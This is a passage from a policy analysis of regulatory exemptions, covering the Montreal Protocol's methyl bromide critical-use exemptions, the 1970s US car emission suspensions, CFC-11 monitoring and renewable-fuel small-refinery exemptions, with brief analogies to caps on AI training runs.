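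This is a real objection to treating an industry as one player, but the model assumes the regulator knows every firm's costs. It also requires a firm that expects to gain more from a strict rule than from a joint refusal to prepare. Among AI developers, that might be a company with unusually efficient training methods, which could do more than its rivals under the same cap. Officials could encourage such a company to come forward by asking competitors for evidence before exempting anyone.

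### How an outlet can support a stricter limit

Exemptions also let lawmakers set a demanding limit without being certain that everyone can meet it. In the cotton case, the research institute had expected compliance to take eight years or more, mainly because the makers of dust controls might not be able to supply enough equipment. OSHA allowed four years. The Supreme Court accepted the shorter deadline because mills that could not get the equipment could presumably obtain variances. Without variances, OSHA might have had to give every mill eight years, including those that needed only four.

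The best-known theory of such outlets concerns trade agreements, which often contain escape clauses that let a country suspend its obligations for a time. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled countries that repeatedly set trade barriers without knowing how much pressure their own industries will put on them in future. An escape clause lets a country break its promise when that pressure is unusually strong, provided it accepts a penalty that the parties agreed in advance. The other countries tolerate the breach because the agreement survives it.

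The clause also helps before governments sign. They may refuse a commitment that could become unbearable. Rosendorff and Milner argue that flexibility reassures governments that the division of long-term gains is not permanent, and find that agreements with an escape clause are easier to reach and more durable. Using the clause has to be burdensome enough to discourage routine use, but not so burdensome that a country in real trouble would leave the agreement instead.

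An invented example shows how the price affects the result. Suppose that a limit is worth 50 to each country if everyone obeys it. Obeying usually costs a country 40, but there is a 10% chance that it will cost 300. Under a limit with no outlet, the expected cost is:

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 300 = 66

Since this exceeds 50, no country signs. Now suppose that a country can pay 60 instead of complying. It will comply when that costs 40 and pay when compliance would cost 300:

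0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42

If one breach in ten reduces the value of the agreement from 50 to 45, signing is still worthwhile. A price below 40 would ruin the agreement, because every country would pay rather than comply. A price above 90 would push the expected cost above 45, and the countries would again refuse to sign. The workable range, from 40 to 90, is fairly wide, but the parties need some idea of ordinary compliance costs to find it.

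A fixed price for escape also discourages false excuses. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) considers governments that have private information about the pressure they face. If escape were free, any government could claim to be under great pressure, and its partners could not prove otherwise. When escape costs 60, a government whose compliance costs are 40 has no reason to lie. The partners need only check that any government using the escape has paid for it.

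The same idea appears in pollution control as a price ceiling. Officials issue permits for a fixed quantity of pollution, and firms trade them. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed that firms should also be able to pollute without a permit if they paid a set fee, and should receive a payment for permits they did not use. No firm would pay more for a permit than the fee, so the fee limits the cost of the whole scheme. Pollution stays within the limit unless cutting it turns out to be very expensive, in which case some firms pay the fee and pollution rises above the limit.

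Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010) observe in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* that governments rarely use the innovative pricing schemes that economists have designed for regulators who do not know firms' costs.

Price ceilings also suit some dangers better than others. One extra tonne of an ordinary pollutant usually does about as much harm as the tonne before it, so a government can tolerate a temporary excess and use the fees to reduce pollution elsewhere. If MIRI is right about frontier AI, a single training run above the cap could produce a model that nobody can control, and no later payment would repair the damage. A government could then offer time or money to developers who struggle to comply, but not permission for a larger run. A fee is easier to defend if the danger rises gradually with the number and size of runs.

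### Do parties fail because they can't comply or because they won't?

The value of an exemption depends partly on why parties miss limits. Two well-known papers on international treaties give different explanations.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argue that countries generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. When they fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money, skills or administration to carry it out, or because the necessary changes take time. Punishment does little to solve these problems. Clearer rules, technical help and reporting would do more, and granting an extension to a country that is trying to comply is a sensible part of managing the treaty.

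George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is often high, but that this may be because many treaties require little. They call an agreement deep if it makes countries behave very differently from how they would have without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a country gains by breaking it while others comply, and the stronger the enforcement has to be. If they are right, generous exemptions would help a treaty look successful while its members avoided its difficult requirements.

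The two explanations can both be true of different parties, but they lead to different expectations about what happens under a staged limit:

| What to observe | If parties lack the means to comply | If parties lack the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Who misses the steps | Mainly those with little money or expertise | Rich and capable parties too |
| Effect of stricter steps | More failures where the means are missing | More failures wherever breaking the limit becomes more profitable |
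| Effect of money, training and clearer rules | Failures fall | Little change |
| Effect of penalties | Little change | Failures fall |
| Requests for exemptions | They decline as equipment and skills spread | They continue while an exemption costs less than compliance |

A high rate of compliance is weak evidence for either view unless the limit changed behaviour. If the first step of a training cap were close to what developers already did, nearly all of them would comply, but that would be little evidence that they would accept a later step that cut their largest runs by 90%. To measure how much a step changed behaviour, an analyst has to estimate what developers would have done without it.

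Failure is also hard to interpret, because a firm that deliberately held back in the game above would be just as unable to comply on the day of the deadline as a firm that had tried and failed. The two differ in what they did beforehand. If a party had the means, ordered no equipment and then asked for relief, the case supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. If it invested early and still fell short, or began to comply once it received help, the case supports Chayes and Chayes. Dated progress reports, like those OSHA requires, would let officials tell the two apart before deciding on an exemption.

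## What did exemptions do under the Montreal Protocol?

Exemptions from the Montreal Protocol kept the pesticide methyl bromide in use for twenty years after developed countries were supposed to stop using it, but the exempted amount shrank by about 30% a year in the first decade. Governments had to reapply every year, and experts reviewed the requests. The treaty did not limit the use of methyl bromide to fumigate traded goods against pests, and this use fell by only about a fifth in two decades.

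### Freezes, cuts and later deadlines

The treaty dates from 1987 and restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. A schedule usually begins with a freeze, which stops a country from going above its baseline. Percentage cuts follow, and most schedules end at zero. Developing countries start later and have longer. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex E*, published by the treaty's administrative office, gives these steps for methyl bromide:

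| Step | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1991 | Average of 1995–1998 |
| Freeze | 1995 | 2002 |
| First cut | 25% in 1999 | 20% in 2005 |
| Further cuts | 50% in 2001, 70% in 2003 | None |
| Zero, apart from critical uses | 2005 | 2015 |

The limits apply to production and to consumption, which has a special meaning:

consumption = production + imports − exports

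Under the Protocol, a tonne of a controlled substance counts towards a country's limit when the country makes or imports it, not when someone uses it. A company could therefore stockpile the substance before a deadline and sell it afterwards without breaking the limit.

The developing countries' baseline also had a weakness, because a country could raise its later limits by using more methyl bromide through 1998. The treaty's members (the "parties") chose the baseline in 1995, in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, when three of its four years were still to come.

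Richer countries also help developing countries pay for the switch through the Multilateral Fund, which finances new equipment, training and stronger controls. The fund made $25 million a year available for methyl bromide in 1998 and 1999. For 2024–2026, it had a record $965 million across all chemicals, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

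Funding will be tighter in 2027–2029. AllAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the treaty's expert panel estimated the need for those years at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties settled on $695 million in November 2026, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The total is 43% below the panel's lower estimate. If poorer countries now start to miss their steps, the Chayes argument that countries fail for lack of means will look stronger.

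A country that misses a step goes before the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties, and can also report itself. The committee usually agrees a plan with the country for returning to compliance. The full meeting of parties can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. The parties have been slow to suspend rights. At their 2025 meeting they suspended a country's right to trade HCFCs (refrigerants and foam-making gases) with other members, which the Ozone Secretariat describes as a first.

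Trade restrictions also give countries a reason to join. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the parties agreed in 1997 to ban trade in methyl bromide with countries that had not accepted the amendment controlling it.

### The test for a critical use

Growers injected methyl bromide into the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops because it killed insects, weeds and diseases in one treatment. Mills and warehouses used it too. Developed countries had agreed to phase it out by 2010. In 1997, they brought the deadline forward to 2005 and added an exemption for critical uses. Nobody can know whether they would have accepted the earlier deadline without the exemption, but the deal fits the theory that exemptions make stricter limits easier to accept.

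Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* contains the test. A use is critical only if the government requesting the exemption determines that:

- losing methyl bromide for that use would cause "a significant market disruption"; and
- the user has "no technically and economically feasible alternatives" that are acceptable for health and the environment and suit the crop and the circumstances.

Even then, countries may produce or import more only if users have done everything feasible to reduce their use and emissions, existing stocks are insufficient, and somebody is making a proper effort to develop alternatives and get them approved.

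This test is more generous than OSHA's for cotton dust because it applies to the individual user, not the industry as a whole. One nursery could qualify because of its soil or local laws even if most growers of the same crop had already switched. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/4*, from 2004, the parties recognised that feasible alternatives exist for most uses but are not always feasible in the circumstances for which governments request exemptions.

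The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the treaty's expert panel, reviews the evidence on alternatives, stocks and research. Decision IX/6 doesn't include the test's remaining condition, market disruption, in that review, so each government judges it for itself.

In the United States, growers applied for exemptions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reviewed the applications before the government sent a combined request to the Ozone Secretariat. TEAP's methyl bromide committee could recommend the full amount, recommend less, or ask for more information. The parties then decided at their annual meeting, and the EPA issued a rule to put the decision into effect. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* explains that each round took up to three years. The American request for 2009, for example, went to the secretariat in December 2006 and covered 15 crops or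 uses, according to EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

This long notice avoided the problem with the American fuel-economy petitions, because a grower who was refused usually had time to try something else. But growers also had to predict three years ahead which alternatives would work, and a cautious grower would ask for more than they needed.

From 2004 the parties added conditions that made it harder for exemptions to grow. Governments had to avoid any increase in consumption except in unforeseen circumstances, and to write a strategy for ending their critical uses. When a government requested an exemption for another year, the committee started from the last amount the parties had approved. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1* calls the exemptions "limited, temporary derogations".

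Emergencies had a separate process. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country could use up to 20 tonnes just by notifying the secretariat, and the experts would review the case afterwards.

### How fast the exemptions shrank

TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) lists what developed countries requested and received. The last column combines this with the EPA's percentages and, from 2014, with the American baseline of 25,528 tonnes in EPA's *Other Regulatory Information*:

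| Year | Requested (tonnes) | Granted (tonnes) | Granted to the US, as % of its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,100 | 37 |
| 2006 | 15,600 | 13,400 | 32 |
| 2007 | 10,700 | 9,200 | 26 |
| 2008 | 8,300 | 7,000 | 21 |
| 2009 | 6,200 | 5,300 | 17 |
| 2010 | 4,000 | 3,900 | 13 |
| 2011 | 2,900 | 2,300 | 8 |
| 2012 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 4 |
| 2013 | 740 | 610 | 2.2 |
| 2014 | 480 | 480 | 1.7 |
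| 2015 | 410 | 410 | 1.5 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 0.9 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 |

The phase-out started poorly. In 2003 and 2004, the treaty limited the United States to 30% of its baseline. For 2005, when the limit should have dropped to zero, the parties granted it critical-use exemptions for 37%. American companies produced or imported less than that for critical uses, but the 7,613 tonnes they acquired were still 29.8% of the baseline, so new supply in the first year of the ban was almost exactly at the old limit.

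The companies also had large stocks. TEAP cites an American inventory of 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the country's exemption for 2005. That is hard to reconcile with the condition that countries should use existing stocks first. TEAP replies that the stocks belonged to private firms, which could not always make them available for critical uses, and that trade needs some reserve. The inventory fell by about 3,000 tonnes the following year.

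Because of these stocks, the table probably overstates how quickly growers switched. A grower who no longer appeared in a request might have adopted an alternative, or might have been using methyl bromide stockpiled before 2005. TEAP gives the same warning. But the error should shrink over time, since a stock of 13,000 tonnes could not have supplied continued use on that scale for more than a few years.

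On the other hand, growers often used less than the parties allowed. In 2005, Australia, Canada, the European Union, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and the United States together used 11,540 of the 16,041 tonnes granted to them, or 72%:

| | Granted for 2005 (tonnes) | Used in 2005 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9,553 | 7,170 |
| European Union | 4,393 | 2,530 |
| Israel | 1,089 | 1,089 |
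| Japan | 748 | 547 |
| Australia | 147 | 115 |
| Canada | 62 | 45 |
| New Zealand | 50 | 45 |

The unused amounts suggest governments had asked for a safety margin. By the end that margin had disappeared. Canada used all its 5.0 tonnes in 2022 and all its 4.7 tonnes in 2023.

From 2005 to 2016 the exemptions fell by a factor of 60, an average of 31% a year. Over those twelve years, developed countries received 86% of the tonnes they asked for, and EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* puts the American figure at around 90%. Most of the decline came from governments asking for less. The expert review may have encouraged this, since a government had to show every year that alternatives were still unavailable, but alternatives were also improving, and nobody can separate the two effects precisely.

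The European Union cut its exemptions from 4,393 tonnes to zero in four years. The United States took twelve years, and by 2011 it held 88% of what the parties granted. Some of the American delay may have been unavoidable because crops and soils differ, but Europe also grows strawberries and tomatoes. American growers also had less reason to hurry when they could expect to get most of what they requested.

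Nothing in the record proves that growers held back on purpose. If they did, it did not work very well, because American exemptions shrank every year and the cuts grew from 15% in 2006 to 52% in 2012. In the earlier example, an exemption saved the ten firms the whole cost of complying. Methyl bromide users got a smaller exemption each year, so they gained much less by waiting.

The last few tonnes took longest to phase out. Canada received an exemption for 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020, and its remaining user was a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Nurseries in other countries had switched to different fumigants, but the island's government would not permit these because they might pollute the groundwater. Growing the plants without soil was expensive and hard to do on a large scale. The main obstacle was therefore another environmental rule, which had to count the same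 as a missing technology under the critical-use test. Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes for 2025. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) records no new requests in 2026.

Developing countries had a much easier transition. By their 2015 deadline they had replaced 91.5% of the uses that the treaty controls, mostly through projects paid for by the Multilateral Fund, other governments and their own budgets. Their exemptions peaked at 388 tonnes in 2016, shared by Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa, and were down to 19 tonnes in 2023. They had ten more years than developed countries and could copy alternatives that already worked. Their record may also look better than it was, since the treaty didn't require them to report stocks from before 2015. TEAP thinks unreported stocks may still amount to about 1,000 tonnes.

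### The uses with no limit

Many countries require exporters to fumigate logs, grain or fruit to kill insects. A quarantine treatment targets a particular pest that the importing country wants to keep out. A pre-shipment treatment happens shortly before export, to meet official requirements that the goods are free of ordinary pests. When the parties brought methyl bromide under the treaty in 1992, they exempted both uses from its controls because they believed that no alternatives existed for such varied treatments, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Methyl bromide*. Countries only became obliged to report these uses in 1999.

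This carve-out has no ceiling or expiry date and requires no yearly request. Consumption stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than 20 years, according to Ozone Secretariat (2024). From 2005 to 2016 it totalled roughly 120,000 tonnes, twice the amount granted to developed countries under critical-use exemptions. TEAP reports that consumption has since fallen to about 8,000 tonnes a year.

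Some countries cut their use by half or more even though the treaty did not require it. Ozone Secretariat (2019) puts these reductions at about 3,500 tonnes, but increases in other countries cancelled them out. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, notes that agricultural trade grew over the same period, so use per unit of trade may have fallen. That is a fair defence of the exporters' efforts, but total emissions are what affect the ozone layer.

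The contrast with critical uses doesn't by itself prove that yearly review works better than a carve-out, because quarantine treatments are harder to replace. An exporter can change its method only if the importing country accepts the new one, and a failed treatment could let in a pest that destroys forests or harvests. But the Ozone Secretariat's 2024 paper cites an estimate by TEAP's methyl bromide committee that existing alternatives could replace 30–40% of the methyl bromide in these treatments, or 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes a year. That part remained because nobody had to justify it, not because it was technically difficult to replace.

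Recent reductions show how much countries could cut their use of methyl bromide when they tried. China used about 300 tonnes a year to treat wooden packaging from 2012 to 2014, then switched almost entirely to heat and was using 2 tonnes a year by 2023. For logs shipped from New Zealand to China, phosphine fumigation and bark removal now replace some 2,000 tonnes a year. Japan reduced its use partly by removing pests from its quarantine list.

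TEAP also reports continuing confusion over which treatments qualify for the quarantine and pre-shipment exemption. In 2017, treating soil before planting was one of the five largest uses that countries counted under this exemption, although strawberry growers needed a critical-use exemption for the same kind of treatment. Some of this use was legitimate, for instance if young plants had to be free of a pest before they crossed a border. But growers faced no limit if their paperwork classed the treatment as quarantine, and otherwise faced a ban. Surveys have also found methyl bromide in uses that the parties neither approved nor exempted.

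TEAP now suggests that the parties limit the exemption for pre-shipment uses and concentrate on quarantine. It considers several pre-shipment alternatives at least as effective as methyl bromide and safer for people. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that ending all emissions from quarantine and pre-shipment use would quickly cut the atmosphere's load of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine by about 10%. But exporters and quarantine agencies have built their procedures around methyl bromide over three decades without a limit, and some will presumably resist.

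### Asthma inhalers

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the treaty's first target. Developed countries had to stop producing them by 1996, but asthma inhalers used CFCs to push the medicine into the lungs. The parties had created an essential-use exemption in 1992 for cases like this. To qualify, a use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and have no feasible alternative. This was narrower than the later rule for methyl bromide, under which disruption to a market could justify an exemption.

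According to UNEP, besides checking whether an alternative existed, the experts had to advise on the quantity, how to control emissions, and whether existing stocks could meet the need. They also had to advise on how long the use would remain essential and what would make alternatives available sooner, so the exemption came with a plan for ending it.

To replace the CFCs in inhalers, manufacturers had to redesign valves and formulations and show regulators that each new product was safe and delivered the right dose. An immediate ban would have endangered patients who had no part in the companies' decisions. Later the concern shifted to price. TEAP (2004) examined whether ending CFC production in developed countries would make affordable inhalers scarce in developing ones. The United States stopped the sale of CFC inhalers containing albuterol, the most common asthma reliever, at the end of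 2008, and the worldwide transition was complete by the mid-2010s.

Most of the new inhalers used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed to phase down HFCs too, so manufacturers are changing propellants again. TEAP counts at least ten companies developing inhalers with gases that warm the climate less, and the first of these inhalers has gone on sale in the United Kingdom. TEAP warns that small manufacturers in poorer countries may struggle to afford the change. Ending the exemption in the 1990s because HFC inhalers were expected would have been too strict, but an exemption that lasted until there was a permanent solution would probably still be in force.

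### Emissions that nobody reported

All the figures on exemptions depend on honest reporting by governments, which depend in turn on companies. By the end of October 2025, 194 of 198 parties had sent in their data for 2024, according to UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). But these data leave out illegal production, because a factory that makes a banned chemical will not declare it.

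The most serious known case involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Developing countries had to stop producing CFCs by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero for several years before that. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues published measurements in *Nature* that contradicted the reports. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was still falling, but since 2012 only about half as fast as before.

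Scientists can turn such measurements into an estimate of emissions. If B is the total amount of a gas in the atmosphere and τ is its average lifetime, natural processes destroy about B/τ each year, so:

emissions = yearly change in B + B/τ

Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 with a lifetime of 50 years. Natural processes then remove 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions that year must have been 50,000 tonnes. If the annual fall then slows to 35,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to 65,000.

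Some emissions were expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades. Changes in air circulation could also have slowed the decline. Montzka's team found that neither was likely to explain the whole slowdown. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 coincided with high readings of other industrial gases from East Asia. The team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 again.

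A year later, Matt Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are close enough to detect individual plumes of pollution, and weather models to trace where the air had come from. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That explained at least 40–60% of the global increase. The researchers could not assign the rest, because large parts of the world have no station nearby.

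The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11. China's government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. In 2021, Montzka's and Rigby's groups reported that global emissions had returned by 2019 to roughly their level before the increase.

Unlike company reports, atmospheric measurements covered every producer, including those that hid, and scientists in one country could use them to check another country's claims without permission to enter it. Measurements can also clear countries of suspicion. For example, TEAP's estimates of emissions of halon 1301, a firefighting gas, continue to agree well with atmospheric measurements.

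The method has limits, though. About six years passed between the first excess emissions and the 2018 paper. Measurements at a distant station can identify a region but not a company, so inspectors have to find the factory. The measurements also cannot detect gas in a sealed cylinder, and much of the CFC-11 that went into foam will leak out only over the coming decades. The method works only for activities that release a recognisable substance into the air, and AI training does not release one.

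Methyl bromide is harder to monitor than CFC-11 because oceans and plants emit it naturally and because some uses remain legal. TEAP cites research from China that found unexplained emissions of about 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year, equal to between half and slightly more than all of reported quarantine and pre-shipment use. Air measurements cannot show whether the gas came from an unreported legal treatment, an illegal one or a leaking stock, whereas under a total ban any new source would be suspicious.

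The parties have a similar problem with HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Observed emissions exceed what countries report. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked scientists for more analysis. They also discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on issues such as arrangements for host countries. Eight years after the discovery of the CFC-11 emissions, the monitoring network still has gaps where a new source could go unnoticed.

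## Did polluters meet deadlines that officials could postpone?

American carmakers met the main limits of a 1970 law, but five or six years late. Small oil refineries still win exemptions from renewable-fuel quotas twenty years after the quotas began. About 200 industrial sites have a two-year reprieve from new toxic-air limits, so nobody can tell yet whether they will comply. Power plants nearly always complied with the Acid Rain Program. Officials had very little power to excuse them, but the plants also had an easier task.

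### The 90% cut in car emissions

Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, describes how Congress lost patience with the car industry. A cabinet secretary had testified in 1967 that emission controls tended to "meander along" until regulation sped them up, and in 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay them. At the end of 1970 Congress required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the levels allowed for 1970 models. EPA set the limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile.

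The law let EPA suspend the limits once, for one year, if it found that:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the carmaker had made "all good faith efforts" to comply;
- the carmaker had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough; and
- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that the technology was available.

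This test was demanding because the second condition excluded companies that had held back on purpose, and the fourth gave EPA a source of evidence that the industry did not control. EPA also had to decide within 60 days of an application, nearly three years before the limits took effect.

Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed within weeks. EPA refused all five in May. It had data on 500 test cars, but only one had met the limits and none had run the 50,000 miles for which a car had to stay within them. EPA therefore had to predict the result:

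emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, EPA used a factor of 0.80, which meant that emissions would fall as the cars aged. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. With EPA's factor, a car that emitted 0.51 grams at 4,000 miles would meet the limit of 0.41 at 50,000. With the Academy's, it could emit only 0.16 grams at 4,000 miles and still meet the limit. Whether the technology counted as available depended on this factor, which nobody had measured.

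Four of the companies went to court. Leventhal accepted that EPA could count on technology improving before 1975, but he said the agency had to show its method of prediction was reliable and had not explained why emissions should fall with age.

Leventhal also considered whether it would be worse to refuse a suspension wrongly or to grant one wrongly. An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct a wrongful refusal by relaxing the limits later, but could not undo a wrongful suspension. Leventhal thought a late correction would punish the company that had prepared best. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors could not meet the limits in 1974, the government would probably relax them to a level the company could reach, because it would never shut an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. Ford would then be selling cars that cost more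 and drove worse than General Motors' cars. A year's delay, by contrast, would do little environmental harm by the Academy's estimate, since 1974 cars were already much cleaner than older ones. Much of his argument depends on that estimate. If a year's delay could do irreversible damage, as MIRI fears from large training runs, the official's view would be safer.

ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) notes that the court sent the case back to EPA instead of ordering a suspension itself. In April, in EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (1973), the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, now granted the one-year suspension but imposed interim limits slightly stricter than those Ford had offered to meet. He set tighter limits for California so that carmakers would first introduce catalytic converters, which turn the pollutants in exhaust into less harmful gases, there.

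More delays followed. Congress postponed the final limits in 1974, during the energy crisis, and EPA did so again in 1975. That June the White House (1975) proposed looser limits, citing fuel economy and possible health risks from the converters themselves. A draft bill in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library would have kept the 1975–76 limits until the 1981 model year. In 1977 Congress settled on a schedule that held:

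| Model year | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975, as ordered in 1970 | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| 1975–1979, as applied in most states | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 (7.0 for some models with a waiver) |

A similar cut in nitrogen oxides, due in 1976, took until the mid-1990s.

### Did the delays defeat the law?

On one reading, the carmakers won. They said they could not comply, and Congress and EPA repeatedly gave way. Cars stay on the road for a decade or more, so each model year built to looser limits added to pollution long afterwards. There is also evidence that the industry exaggerated the difficulty. Before the court ruled, Honda had an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, although it was for a small car and the technology would have been harder to apply to a large American one.

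On the other reading, the threat worked even though the government postponed the deadline. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) points out that carmakers still introduced the first catalytic converters in 1975. In 1981 they added the three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, credit regulation with the introduction of both devices. They stress that the result depended on whether companies believed EPA would enforce the rules, on competition within the industry and on how uncertain the technology was.

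The dates partly support both readings. Converters reached most new American cars in 1975, when the interim limits took effect, and the better version arrived with the final carbon monoxide limit. The limits very likely caused this. But the same dates suggest that the industry acted when a limit took effect, so postponing the final limits probably delayed the better converter too.

The first suspension is easier to defend than the later ones. Ruckelshaus kept an interim limit that cut hydrocarbons by about 63% from the 1970 level and carbon monoxide by 56%, so carmakers still had to act during the extra year. They also needed another industry to supply unleaded petrol, because leaded petrol ruins converters. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the phase-out of lead to 1974, when EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters.

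In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues find that new cars' emissions per mile have fallen by more than 99% since 1967, and they attribute most of the decline to the programme's standards.

The concession for light trucks lasted much longer than the suspensions. International Harvester's light trucks carried heavy loads that raised exhaust temperatures, and the company could not meet the 1975 limits without making the trucks unfit for their purpose. Leventhal ruled that Congress had meant the 90% cut for passenger cars, so it did not apply to light trucks from any manufacturer. Including every manufacturer was fair to International Harvester's competitors, but light trucks kept looser limits until the 2000s. By then Americans were buying about as many light trucks, including sport utility vehicles, as cars.

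### Small refineries and renewable fuel

EPA sets the share of renewable fuel, mostly ethanol, that American refiners must blend into the petrol and diesel they sell. Refiners can instead buy credits from companies that blend more. The required share rises in steps instead of falling, but the problem of excusing refiners that struggle to meet it is the same.

Congress exempted small refineries, which process no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, from the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) until 2010. According to EPA's *RFS Small Refinery Exemptions*, the law then allowed a two-year extension, and since 2013 a refinery has been able to petition for an exemption every year. The refinery must demonstrate "disproportionate economic hardship", which the law does not define, but it does not have to show when it will be able to comply.

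If a refinery sells 600 million gallons of fuel a year, the required share is 10% and a credit costs $1, an exemption saves it $60 million a year. It is less clear whether the refinery needs the money. If every other refiner pays ten cents a gallon for credits, the market price of fuel should rise by about ten cents, and a small refinery that buys credits gets its money back from customers. An exempt refinery would collect the higher price without buying the credits. Refiners say local competition keeps them from passing on the full cost.

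Officials have applied the same test with opposite results. EPA granted seven exemptions for 2015, under President Obama, and 35 for 2017, under President Trump. In 2022, under President Biden, it denied more than a hundred petitions, reasoning that refineries recover the cost in their prices. It also reversed 31 exemptions it had already granted.

The courts added to the confusion. In 2020 an appeals court ruled that a refinery whose exemption had lapsed could not get an "extension", but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in 2021. Appeals courts then struck down most of the 2022 denials. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that challenges to those denials belonged in the federal appeals court in Washington, not in regional courts that might disagree with each other. According to ALL4's *U.S. EPA Processes Renewable Fuel Standard Small Refinery Exemption Backlog*, EPA had already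 denied 93 of the petitions pending that summer, and the courts had sent them back.

EPA decided the whole backlog at once. EPA's *August 2025 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2025) covers 175 petitions from 38 refineries, some of them about fuel sold nine years earlier. Three more rounds of decisions followed:

| Date of decision | Full exemption | Half exemption | Denied | Ineligible |
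|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 63 | 77 | 28 | 7 |
| November 2025 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 August 2026 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 31 August 2026 | 18 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

In total, officials granted 186 of 231 petitions, or about 80%, exempting the refinery from at least half of what it owed. The half exemptions are a sensible refinement, because officials can now give a refinery in moderate difficulty partial relief instead of choosing between a full exemption and none.

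Late decisions, however, treat refineries unequally. When EPA exempts a refinery for a past year, it returns the credits the refinery handed over for that year. But a credit can normally be used only for the year the fuel was produced and the year after. A refinery that obeyed the rule in 2018 and won an exemption in 2025 got back credits it could no longer use, whereas one that had not handed over credits while its case was in court no longer had to.

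### Who carries the exempted share

Suppose refiners sell 200 billion gallons of fuel and the government wants 20 billion gallons of it to be renewable. It sets each refiner's required share at 10%. If it later exempts refineries that sell 10 billion gallons, the rest will blend only 19 billion. To keep the total at 20 billion, it has to raise everyone else's share to about 10.5%.

Until 2020, EPA did not include expected exemptions in this calculation, so each exemption reduced the total. EPA now predicts exemptions from a three-year average and raises the shares in advance. This protects farmers and ethanol producers, but refiners without an exemption have to meet higher shares.

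The method works only if EPA predicts the exemptions correctly. For 2025, EPA expected to exempt refineries from 990 million credits. In its August decisions, EPA (2026) exempted them from 1.76 billion, because more refineries had applied and some had run into financial trouble. It promised to add the missing 770 million to the quotas for 2026 and 2027.

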